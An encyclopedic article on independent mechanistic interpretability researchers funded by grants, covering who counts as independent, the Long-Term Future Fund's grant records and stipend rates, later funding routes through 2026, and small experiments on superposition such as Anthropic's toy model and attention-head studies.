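# Grant-funded independent researchers in mechanistic interpretability

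## Who these researchers are and what they study

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. AI companies and some universities and non-profit laboratories employ teams to do this. Since about 2022, individuals without an employer have also taken part. They live on philanthropic grants that last a few months at a time, and often complete a short training programme first. They publish mainly on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and on the preprint server arXiv.

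Logan Smith is one of these researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded grantmaker that has paid many people to work on AI safety, supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, according to its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues). The money was for software to help other safety researchers in January 2022, and for a study of how rewards in training form a model's values in September 2022, according to the fund's previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). By October 2023 Smith's topic was sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the activity of a larger network into simpler parts. Under the name Logan Riggs, Smith shared first authorship of a paper on that method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

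### What counts as independent

People in the field use the word "independent" loosely. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth distinguished a narrow sense, being self-employed, from a broad sense, having one's own research agenda with no template to follow. Wentworth, who lived on LTFF grants while working on the theory of agency, pointed out that someone with a mentor can be self-employed without being independent in the broad sense.

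Researchers are easier to classify by who pays them, who sets their agenda, who supervises them, and who supplies their computing power than by the word "independent" alone. Strictly, an independent researcher chooses their own research and lives on a grant made to them personally, not on a wage from an employer or university. Pay and agenda therefore determine whether someone belongs in the group. Supervision and computing power affect how much use they can make of that freedom, since someone who cannot run large experiments may be able to study relatively few of the topics they are free to choose.

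Many of the borderline cases come from MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a training programme that pairs fellows with mentors for about three months and lets some continue in an extension. According to an older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows had to find outside funding for the extension, usually with their mentor's endorsement, and were then accountable to that funder for their progress. MATS expected them to work with "high autonomy" by that stage. The LTFF funded many of these extensions. One anonymous grantee received four months' support for part-time interpretability research under Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. Chris Mathwin received six months' support, also after MATS, for independent projects on attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words. Mathwin passes the agenda test and the anonymous grantee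 probably does not, although both held personal grants.

The rules have since changed. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS promises in its *Frequently asked questions* to arrange a stipend, housing and compute itself for extensions of six or twelve months. Fellows on those terms have something close to a fixed-term post. For tax purposes, though, MATS tells fellows to treat the stipend for its main programme as a private grant to an individual for independent research.

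Volunteers are hard to classify for a different reason, because some have a day job elsewhere and are not grant-funded, while others have a stipend and may be. EleutherAI, a research collective that grew out of an online chat server, has long relied on people who join its projects without a salary. In August 2023 the LTFF paid Cindy Wu for four months of work that was to include extending a master's thesis, leading a team at a summer research programme, and working with EleutherAI on the interpretability of language models. The fund required that at least one month go to unpaid projects. The grant covered time that the host organizations did not pay for, on agendas Wu would partly share with them.

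Students who receive personal grants are borderline cases of independent researchers because they still work in an academic setting. Matthias Dellago's stipend from the LTFF covered six months on a master's thesis about the mechanistic interpretability of attention, and a thesis has a supervisor and examiners regardless of who funds it. Zachary Furman's stipend supported work in Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne. Alexander Turner once received a top-up to a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic centre in Berkeley, so two funders shared the cost.

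Researchers stop being independent when they found an organization, though grant lists may not show when this happens. Jessica Rumbelow worked with Matthew Watkins during MATS on anomalous tokens, odd strings of text that make language models misbehave. In March 2023 the LTFF made a grant in Rumbelow's name, but it was seed funding for Leap Laboratories, a new research organization. Marius Hobbhahn held a personal grant for AI safety research in early 2022 and later co-founded Apollo Research. MATS counts both organizations among those its alumni helped start.

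The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper had contributors with varying degrees of independence. It lists Hoagy Cunningham with EleutherAI and MATS, Aidan Ewart with EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Smith with EleutherAI alone, Lee Sharkey with Apollo Research, and Robert Huben with no affiliation. Cunningham, Ewart and Smith received stipends from the LTFF and gave personal Gmail accounts as their contact addresses, so their EleutherAI affiliation probably reflects collaboration rather than employment. However, Cunningham's grant was for finishing a draft by the end of a MATS phase, and Ewart's covered part-time work. The LTFF's managers chose to highlight the paper to donors, but its method built on an earlier study led by Sharkey, a researcher at an established organization.

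### The usual path

These researchers start by studying, alone or on a course. Some have received grants for this stage too. Nathaniel Monson planned to use six months of LTFF support partly to solve one of the 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability that Nanda had published as starting points for newcomers. Joseph Bloom took ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for safety research, and a referee ranked Bloom among its top three participants.

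A mentored programme often comes next. MATS asks fellows for 40 hours a week over twelve weeks and tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS is no longer the only choice, and Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) compares the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

According to a rough model that Wentworth relayed from Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, an alignment researcher applying for funding needs one of three things: a proposal that clearly shows an understanding of the problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers know and trust, or public writing that shows the same understanding. Good proposals of that kind were rare, so Wentworth advised newcomers to write on LessWrong first. Much of a training programme's value to a future grantee is that a mentor can supply the reference.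 One team that applied to continue its MATS project had no established research record, but strong references made its evaluator much more enthusiastic. The application form took Wentworth about a day, and the fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days.

A successful applicant receives a stipend grant, which is money for living costs over a fixed period, usually two to twelve months. It doesn't include the health insurance, office or administrative help that normally comes with a job. In return, the funder typically gets a forum post or a preprint. Nicky Pochinkov's grant specified publication on LessWrong, and Dellago's specified arXiv and a blog post. Formal publication may come much later or not at all. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already written up research for LessWrong on steering language models when the LTFF paid for outside writers to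 help turn it into academic papers.

When a grant ends, the researcher applies again, takes a job or leaves research. Smith renewed, as did Sviatoslav Chalnev, who held stipends for independent interpretability research in 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired some of the people the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Bloom's application, encouraged Bloom to apply to safety organizations as well. Larsen thought that working at one is generally more productive than working alone, but recommended the grant partly because those jobs were so hard to get. Bloom later won more funding. The grant lists don't show who leaves research altogether, so the path looks smoother in the records than it must have been.

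The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided in 2026 to close it. Its parent, EA Funds, opened a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply, but the new fund's founders are most concerned with getting new organizations started.

### What a fiscal sponsor does

Some grants reach the researcher through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in money for a project with no charity of its own. Convergence Analysis explains to prospective clients in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* that the sponsor holds the funds, issues contracts, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, also handles human resources. Because it is a public charity under American tax law, it can accept money from donors who may give only to charities. Ashgro typically charges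 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue.

Some sponsors restrict how a project uses its funds and watch its activities closely, while others leave it largely alone. *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), from Northeastern University School of Law, recommends considering how much control a sponsor keeps before choosing one. A researcher with a permissive sponsor can be as free as one who holds the money in a personal bank account.

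Paying researchers directly can also create legal problems. The LTFF's managers gave legal friction as one reason for stepping back, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) lists grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds. Paying through intermediaries, however, makes independent researchers harder to count. For example, the LTFF's list for June 2023 gives AI Safety Support Ltd. as the grantee for what was in substance a six-month stipend for Jay Bailey to work on one of Bloom's interpretability projects.

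### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each stage of its processing. In Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two language models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, the list passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in 512-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the plural form of a noun. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding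 the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that directions are the natural format because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. They were less certain how to define a feature, but of three working definitions they leaned towards a property that a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own.

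Interpretation would be much easier if every neuron in a network responded to only one thing. Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, do respond specifically to curves. In language models, neurons this specific seem to be rare, and many respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Cunningham and colleagues found that the single dimension that best represented an apostrophe in their model carried different information at different levels of activation.

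Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Polysemanticity could also occur without superposition. A network with only a few features could still represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons, and each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features.

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in that space, and gives them directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. To store an input, it adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction, which measures how far the point lies along it. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others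 it is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The network then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Active features | Readouts of A, B, C | After the ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the overlap does no harm because the ReLU clips both errors to zero. When two are active, the network outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

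Whether the triangle reduces error therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and drop C, which produces an error of 1 whenever C is active, or *p* on average. The triangle's error is about 66 times smaller than this if each feature is active one time in a hundred, but slightly larger if each is active half the time. This is why the hypothesis depends on sparsity, meaning that any given feature is absent from most inputs.

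Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then recover them. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. A network with a ReLU at the output had the same limit when features were frequently active, but began to exceed it as they became sparser. The stored features often formed regular arrangements, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. By their measure, a feature in a triangle occupies two thirds of a dimension and one in an opposite pair occupies half.

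The experiment shows that superposition can happen in a trained network. The experimenters thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks, where features differ in importance and tend to occur together. They also chose the features in their toy networks themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Researchers have to recover the directions from the activations alone, and Smith and his coauthors trained the sparse autoencoders in their 2023 paper to do this.

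## What the grant records show

Two LTFF payout reports, which together cover January 2022 to spring 2024, are the best public evidence of what independent interpretability researchers earn, and other funders published less. The reports list an amount and date for nearly every grant, with a line or two on its purpose, usually in the grantee's own words from the application.

### The fund's totals

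From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, according to Bergal and colleagues. It accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications, or half if desk rejections (quick refusals without a full evaluation) are excluded. From May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported, it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants and accepted 19.3 per cent of applications, or 23.7 per cent excluding desk rejections. These totals cover everything the fund supports, including biosecurity and AI policy.

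The average grant barely changed, at about $37,000 in the first period and $38,000 in the second, but the number of grants fell from roughly 20 a month to 13. The lower acceptance rate is based on 825 applications, or 75 a month, compared with 90 a month in early 2023, so a rise in applications can't explain it.

The fund was short of money. At the end of 2022, when funding for such projects shrank, its managers raised their bar to a level that would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 they had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the second report. An applicant's chances therefore depended a good deal on when they applied.

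### What individuals received

The table below draws on the appendix to the second report, which runs to April 2024, a month past the reporting period. The table includes a grant if it went to one named person and its stated purpose was that person's own study or research on interpretability, sparse autoencoders, sparse coding or the internal workings of language models. It leaves out anonymous grantees, organizations, teams and training programmes. Each grant's length comes from its stated purpose, except for Smith's six-month term, which comes from the report's longer write-up. The monthly figure is the grant amount divided by the number of months, so it includes any expenses the grant covered.

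| Grantee | Award date | Amount | Months | Per month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | July 2023 | $35,000 | 6 | $5,833 | Independent research and open-source tools |
| Bilal Chughtai | August 2023 | $48,084 | 6 | $8,014 | Superposition in attention heads, supervised by Nanda |
| Bryce Meyer | August 2023 | $50,000 | Not stated | – | Open-source interpretability tools |
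| Nathaniel Monson | August 2023 | $70,000 | 6 | $11,667 | Study towards a move into the field |
| Cindy Wu | August 2023 | $5,004 | 4 | $1,251 | Extending a thesis; language model interpretability |
| Ross Nordby | September 2023 | $40,000 | 12, part-time | $3,333 | Independent interpretability research |
| Logan Smith | October 2023 | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 | Sparse autoencoders |
| Bilal Chughtai | October 2023 | $42,460 | Not stated | – | Interpretability, mentored by David Bau |
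| Nicky Pochinkov | October 2023 | $71,695 | 12 | $5,975 | Modularity and goals in language models |
| Matthias Dellago | October 2023 | $25,907 | 6 | $4,318 | Master's thesis on attention |
| Zachary Furman | October 2023 | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 | How structure develops during training |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | October 2023 | $27,892 | 3 | $9,297 | Extracting internal concepts (MATS extension) |
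| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2023 | $35,923 | Not stated | – | Paper on sparse coding, and later research |
| Aidan Ewart | October 2023 | $7,929 | 6, part-time | $1,322 | Language model interpretability |
| Thomas Kwa | December 2023 | $75,000 | 6 | $12,500 | Interpretability and control |
| Chris Mathwin | January 2024 | $28,325 | 6 | $4,721 | Attention, after MATS |
| Yuxiao Li | January 2024 | $45,000 | Not stated | – | Independent research; includes $10,000 for compute |
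| Keith Wynroe | February 2024 | $22,395 | 5 | $4,479 | Further study and open projects after MATS |
| Lukas Fluri | March 2024 | $37,120 | 6 | $6,187 | Unpaid internship on theory and interpretability |
| Egg Syntax | March 2024 | $55,000 | 4 | $13,750 | What language models infer about their users |
| Oscar Balcells | April 2024 | $40,356 | 4 | $10,089 | How chat models refuse requests |
| Joseph Kwon | April 2024 | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 | Limits of current interpretability methods |
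| Sviatoslav Chalnev | April 2024 | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 | Independent interpretability research |
| Danielle Ensign | April 2024 | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 | Circuits in Mamba, a type of language model (MATS extension) |

That makes 24 grants to 22 people, worth $983,090. This sum equals between 15 and 18 per cent of the fund's payments over the period, depending on whether the fund's total includes the four April 2024 awards.

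The median grant paid $6,667 a month, or $80,000 a year, among the 18 grants that had a stated length and didn't mention part-time work. Half of those grants paid between about $5,800 and $10,000 a month. The median stays the same if the two part-time grants are included, and also if the grants to Pochinkov, Dombrowski and Balcells are excluded because their stated purposes don't use the word "interpretability".

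Smith's $40,000 for six months therefore matched the typical rate. Renewal didn't reliably bring a raise. Smith's rate was the same in October 2023 as in January 2022, while Chalnev's six-month rate rose by $5,000. Pochinkov received $50,000 for six months in September 2022 and later $71,695 for a full year, a rate more than a quarter lower.

In an appendix to the first report, Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, explained that fund managers often aimed to pay about 70 per cent of what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work in the same location. If a request was far from that figure, the manager considered changing the amount. Managers were more willing to cut a high request than to increase a low one, so people who asked for little tended to receive little. This may explain some of the spread in the table, where two people continuing work from MATS were paid $4,721 and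 $10,000 a month.

Taken literally, the rule implies that the median grantee could have earned about $114,000 a year in industry. Parikh thought that some could earn over $400,000 doing similar research at an AI company, and 70 per cent of that would be $280,000, far more than any rate in the table. The stipend also had to cover costs that an employer would normally pay, so Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20 to 40 per cent more than an employee. That would make $80,000 in grants comparable to a salary of $57,000 to $67,000.

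Researchers with a longer record could get much larger grants. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work, part of it on the mechanistic interpretability of systems trained with reinforcement learning. Turner's three earlier personal grants had each been about $30,000. Habryka, who evaluated the application, disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought the work had been good enough to prove some of his doubts wrong.

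### Other funders in 2023

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022. The records seldom show it directly funding individual interpretability researchers, but it did recommend $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent work. It didn't publish the length of that grant, so its monthly rate can't be compared with those of other grants.

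Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who can award grants at their discretion. In July 2023 two of them, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, provided $25,000 for Joseph Bloom and $2,500 for Neuronpedia, then an idea for a game about interpreting neurons. Manifund describes the $2,500 as the first money Neuronpedia received.

Bloom, for example, received support from three funders in turn. In February 2023 the LTFF awarded $50,000 for six months. The Manifund money covered about six months after that, and Lightspeed Grants then funded another six. Bloom's progress report on Manifund mentions two significant backers, Abramovitch and someone called Dylan, so the $25,000 was probably only part of the Manifund money. Bloom was also taking part in MATS by then, but didn't accept its funding.

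Lightspeed Grants was a single large round in 2023, open to individuals and paid for mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a panel of about five evaluators, chosen for general reasoning ability and for their networks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published the results alongside its own, for a total of $9.62 million. Eight entries combine a surname with an interpretability topic or, in Bloom's case, a project known from other records to be one:

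| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 |
| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $86,000 |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $52,000 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $50,300 |
| Hiremath Interpretability Tools | $1,000 |

These entries total $464,600, nearly half as much as the LTFF grants above. The list doesn't include grant lengths, and the purpose column for these entries contains only a note that an announcement will follow. Some of the money may have paid for more than one person. The median entry is $56,000, larger than the LTFF's median of $40,000, but it could have covered more months.

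### Where the records fall short

The grant records don't include rejected applicants. The LTFF turned down 666 of the 825 applications in its second period and didn't publish their names or topics, so nobody outside the fund can work out an acceptance rate for interpretability or compare the people it funded with similar people it rejected. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out what the grants achieved.

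In the second period, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund not to name them, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked it not to report their grants publicly. In the first period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to report their grants. Zhang suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because having a public funder can be annoying.

At least five of the anonymous entries in the second report are for interpretability, and they total $442,065. More than half of this was a single $275,000 grant for a research platform, including contractors and computing costs, which is closer to funding for a small organization than a stipend. The two entries that describe six months of support come to about $8,000 and $10,500 a month. Adding them would not change the median, though the 13 unreported grants could.

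Award dates are a poor guide to when the work took place. The fund dated Cunningham's $35,923 grant October 2023 and described it as support for drafting a paper on sparse coding, but the preprint was already public. Cunningham's previous listed grant, $20,000 for six months, came a year earlier and was for research on steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking data. Zhang and colleagues credit the fund with supporting the work on the paper, although the list shows no LTFF money for Cunningham during most of the summer of 2023, when the paper was taking shape.

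Eight of the 24 awards in the table have the same October date, one month after the fund's shortage was at its worst. Some of those grantees had probably been waiting, or had started without the money. That October, the fund also openly paid Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for a study they had already completed, on what happens when a system optimizes too hard for an imperfect measure.

A grant's stated purpose can also go out of date. Bloom's funders had agreed to support research on decision transformers, models that choose actions in simple simulated worlds. Partway through the Manifund grant, Bloom got the two main backers' permission to switch to sparse autoencoders in language models. A count based on application summaries would miss that change and so understate how many grants paid for sparse autoencoder research.

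The reports also contain small errors. According to the second report, Smith received two years of support, which would take four six-month grants, but the two lists contain three. That report's write-up on Smith is about sparse autoencoders, but its heading repeats the purpose of the January 2022 grant. The first report gives the cost of one research retreat as $72,000 in the highlights and $54,543 in the detailed account. Copies of the fund's grants database differ from the reports on some other dates and amounts. The figures here follow the reports, and most of these discrepancies are too small to affect a median.

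### A higher bar for interpretability

In the same report that praised the work on sparse autoencoders, the LTFF's managers announced that they would judge mechanistic interpretability applications more strictly. They reasoned that the field was less neglected now that other funders were supporting it and organizations were hiring for it. This growth was largely due to recent advances, some of them made by the LTFF's own grantees. An additional dollar would presumably do more good in an area with fewer funders, and the managers hoped that a higher bar would encourage people to try other kinds of technical safety research. They called the change mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about the field.

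The early grantees had thus helped make it harder for later ones to get funding. It's difficult to tell how much harder, because the fund's general bar had been falling since September 2023, which would have partly offset the higher bar for interpretability, and the managers didn't publish either threshold. They were still funding the field in April 2024, when their awards included four for interpretability, each worth at least $40,000.

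The reasoning also applies better to some applicants than to others. A researcher whom Anthropic would hire doesn't need a stipend if Anthropic is hiring. For someone at an earlier stage, more company jobs don't replace a grant that covers six months of rent, although the growth of mentored programmes might.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

From 2017 until it closed in 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count. The two reports cover 468 of those grants and about half of the money. The lifetime total doesn't separate out the period after April 2024, so it can't show how many interpretability researchers the fund supported once it had raised its standard for funding.

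When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, they no longer thought they were filling the gap they had filled in 2017. Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, and donors with money from AI companies were looking for ways to spend billions. The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund.

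The new fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It is starting with about $1 million, enough for 25 stipends of the size Smith received. It is unlikely to spend all of that on stipends, because its founders prefer new organizations.

Much of the LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in the summer of 2026. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them, and funders list evaluators they trust or projects they choose themselves. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, forecast $15 million to $25 million for the first round and further rounds every three months. It also describes a faster route, in which an invited grantor can pay someone immediately and recover the money if the next round supports the same project.

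Individuals can apply to the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* promises them fiscal sponsorship if their work qualifies as charitable, which deals with one of the legal problems that wore down the LTFF's managers. Applicants may wait longer than they did with the LTFF, whose median response took about a month. The first round's recommendations were due two months after the application deadline. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that round's grants have now been decided.

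Manifund is quicker and can sometimes get money to a grantee within a week of a recommendation. It announced that it had raised at least $2.25 million for 2025 and was giving each regrantor $100,000 or more. Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, both former independent grantees, were among the regrantors choosing whom to fund.

Very little of that money went to interpretability. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth $2.0 million. Judging by their titles, seven of them, worth about $35,000 in total, were for interpretability. TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, received $18,000 from three regrantors. SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, and related projects received $7,000. The other interpretability grants paid for a workshop, a student's trip to a conference and a study of robot-control models. Forethought,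 a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, received $365,000, about ten times as much as all seven interpretability grants combined.

None of the regrantors' grant titles describes a six-month stipend to work on interpretability, which was common in the LTFF's 2023 lists. A title may not show a project's subject, though, and regrantors did still pay for people's time. One awarded $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research and software engineering. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million again, or $5 million for a larger programme with up to 35 regrantors. It also wanted employees of AI companies to put their own money into the budgets they control.

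Leo Gao, who has been a mentor at MATS, ran a personal microgrant programme. Gao asked for "unusual ambitious ideas" and had made ten grants of $10,000 by mid-2026, mainly for technical safety work, according to Manifund's *Find funding fast*. At the LTFF's typical rate, $10,000 pays for six weeks. That could support a researcher between grants or fund the time for a single experiment, but it wouldn't replace a stipend.

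The largest sums go to organizations. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside networks during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is the foundation's largest AI safety grant and about 30 times the total Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023. Government money also tends to go to organizations. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have assembled £27 million for alignment research. Their first call received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and 60 applications succeeded.

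## Experiments on superposition by individuals

A stipend pays for a researcher's time but seldom for much computing power, so grantees needed questions they could study on cheap hardware. The main experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, are small enough to run on one computer.

### Anthropic's toy model

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress and recover artificial features has only two steps. The first multiplies a list *x* of *n* feature values by a matrix *W*, which turns it into a shorter list of *m* numbers. The second rebuilds the list by multiplying those numbers by the transpose of *W*, adding a bias *b* and applying a ReLU:

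*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction the network uses for one feature. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. The team released a notebook that reproduces several of the figures, so an outsider could rerun the original and then change one thing at a time.

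The switch from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt. In the simplest case, with two features and one dimension, the network can keep the first feature (*W* = [1, 0]), keep the second ([0, 1]), or store the two in opposite directions ([1, −1]). Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied how often both were active, and trained ten networks at each setting.

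A simplified calculation without the bias shows where the jump comes from. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, and the second is *r* times as important as the first. A network that keeps only the first has an average loss of *rp*/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. A network that stores both features in opposite directions makes no error when only one is active. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the average loss is (1 + *r*)*p*²/6. Superposition therefore has the lower loss when *p* is below 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is about 0.18 for a second feature a tenth as important as the first. As *p* falls past that point, the best choice jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change and found it in trained networks as well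 as in their own calculations.

### Two hundred open problems

A newcomer without a supervisor has to find a research question of manageable size. Nanda's series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists many such questions. One post covers polysemanticity and superposition, and others cover small language models, algorithmic tasks and how networks change during training.

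Other people soon made the list easier to use. In March 2023, Jay Bailey posted *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, which let readers sort the problems by difficulty and record what they were working on to avoid duplicating work. A shared online tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has columns for finished work, work in progress, and requests for collaborators or mentors. These tools made public some of what a supervisor would normally know, such as which problems suit a beginner and who has already tried them. A supervisor would also check the results, but people using these tools had to rely on whoever chose to comment.

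*Experiments in Superposition*, by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, describes four small projects on the superposition part of the list. They studied attention heads in a toy model of addition, looked for superposition in models trained on simple children's stories, and reproduced Anthropic's results on computing nonlinear functions. Three of the four authors gave Gmail addresses, and the fourth gave a University of Ottawa address. The four fit the list's intended audience, but that doesn't mean they had grants.

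By July 2024 Nanda no longer recommended the list as a source of problems. It doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders, which Nanda then considered one of the more interesting areas of the field.

### Polysemantic neurons as an accident of training

Two months after Anthropic's paper, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, investigated whether they could train a network so that more of its neurons each respond to a single feature. It is doubtful whether this counts as independent work, because Nicholas Schiefer also co-wrote Anthropic's paper and Adam Jermyn was writing for Anthropic's interpretability team by May 2023.

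Jermyn and colleagues added a hidden layer to the toy model to vary the number of neurons separately from the number of features. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of which were active at a time, into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features. The researchers then switched the features on one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic, or responsive to a single feature, if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response.

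Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but their internal arrangements were very different. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another five had two.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so weak interference from other features didn't activate them. The experimenters therefore started the biases at about −1 and let them shrink slowly toward zero until the neurons began to respond. This produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, without increasing the loss. A small group of polysemantic neurons always remained, 65 when the input had 64 dimensions and 33 when it had 32.

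Much of the polysemanticity in these networks was therefore an accident of training. But the networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. When Jermyn and colleagues reduced the layer to between 256 and 512 neurons, the negative starting bias made the loss slightly worse. They also tried removing connections so that extra neurons would need less compute, but this raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer did better with the same compute. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, so the method would need a lot of compute there. Most later researchers left the network unchanged and tried to separate its features after training, usually with sparse autoencoders.

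### Superposition across attention heads

A transformer's attention layer contains several heads, which can each attend to different earlier tokens (words or parts of words). In May 2023 Anthropic's team described a toy model in which heads appeared to combine their outputs to handle more patterns than there were heads. By July the team had found a simpler explanation for a two-head version. One head made a set of predictions and the other cancelled the wrong ones, so the heads were dividing up the task rather than storing extra patterns in superposition.

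Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) designed a different task in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. They were working in Nanda's group at MATS and had planned to study heads in a real language model, but that task proved awkwardly complicated. Keith Wynroe's LTFF grant came later, in 2024.

The inputs were sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. Two positions held signal numbers between 1 and 4, and the network had to identify which of the ten possible pairs they formed. A single attention layer with two heads learned to do this perfectly. Each head ranked the signal numbers in a fixed order and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the other.

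If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. A 2 can't be present, because the head would have attended to it instead, so the head favours the pairs 3–1, 3–3 and 3–4. The second head attends to 4 and favours 4–4, 4–3 and 4–2. The only pair both heads favour is 3–4, which is correct.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that one head could do the whole task by adding up evidence from both numbers, provided it had at least four internal dimensions. Greenspan and Wynroe had already noted this, but the commenter concluded that a task split between two heads isn't superposition in the usual sense, since the network had enough heads. One of the authors largely agreed in a late reply and was "a lot less impressed" by the work in retrospect. The author still thought that the reversed orders of preference were interesting, and that a harder version with one dimension per head did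 involve interference. The algorithm is a real finding about a small network, but the example no longer supports the claim in the paper's title.

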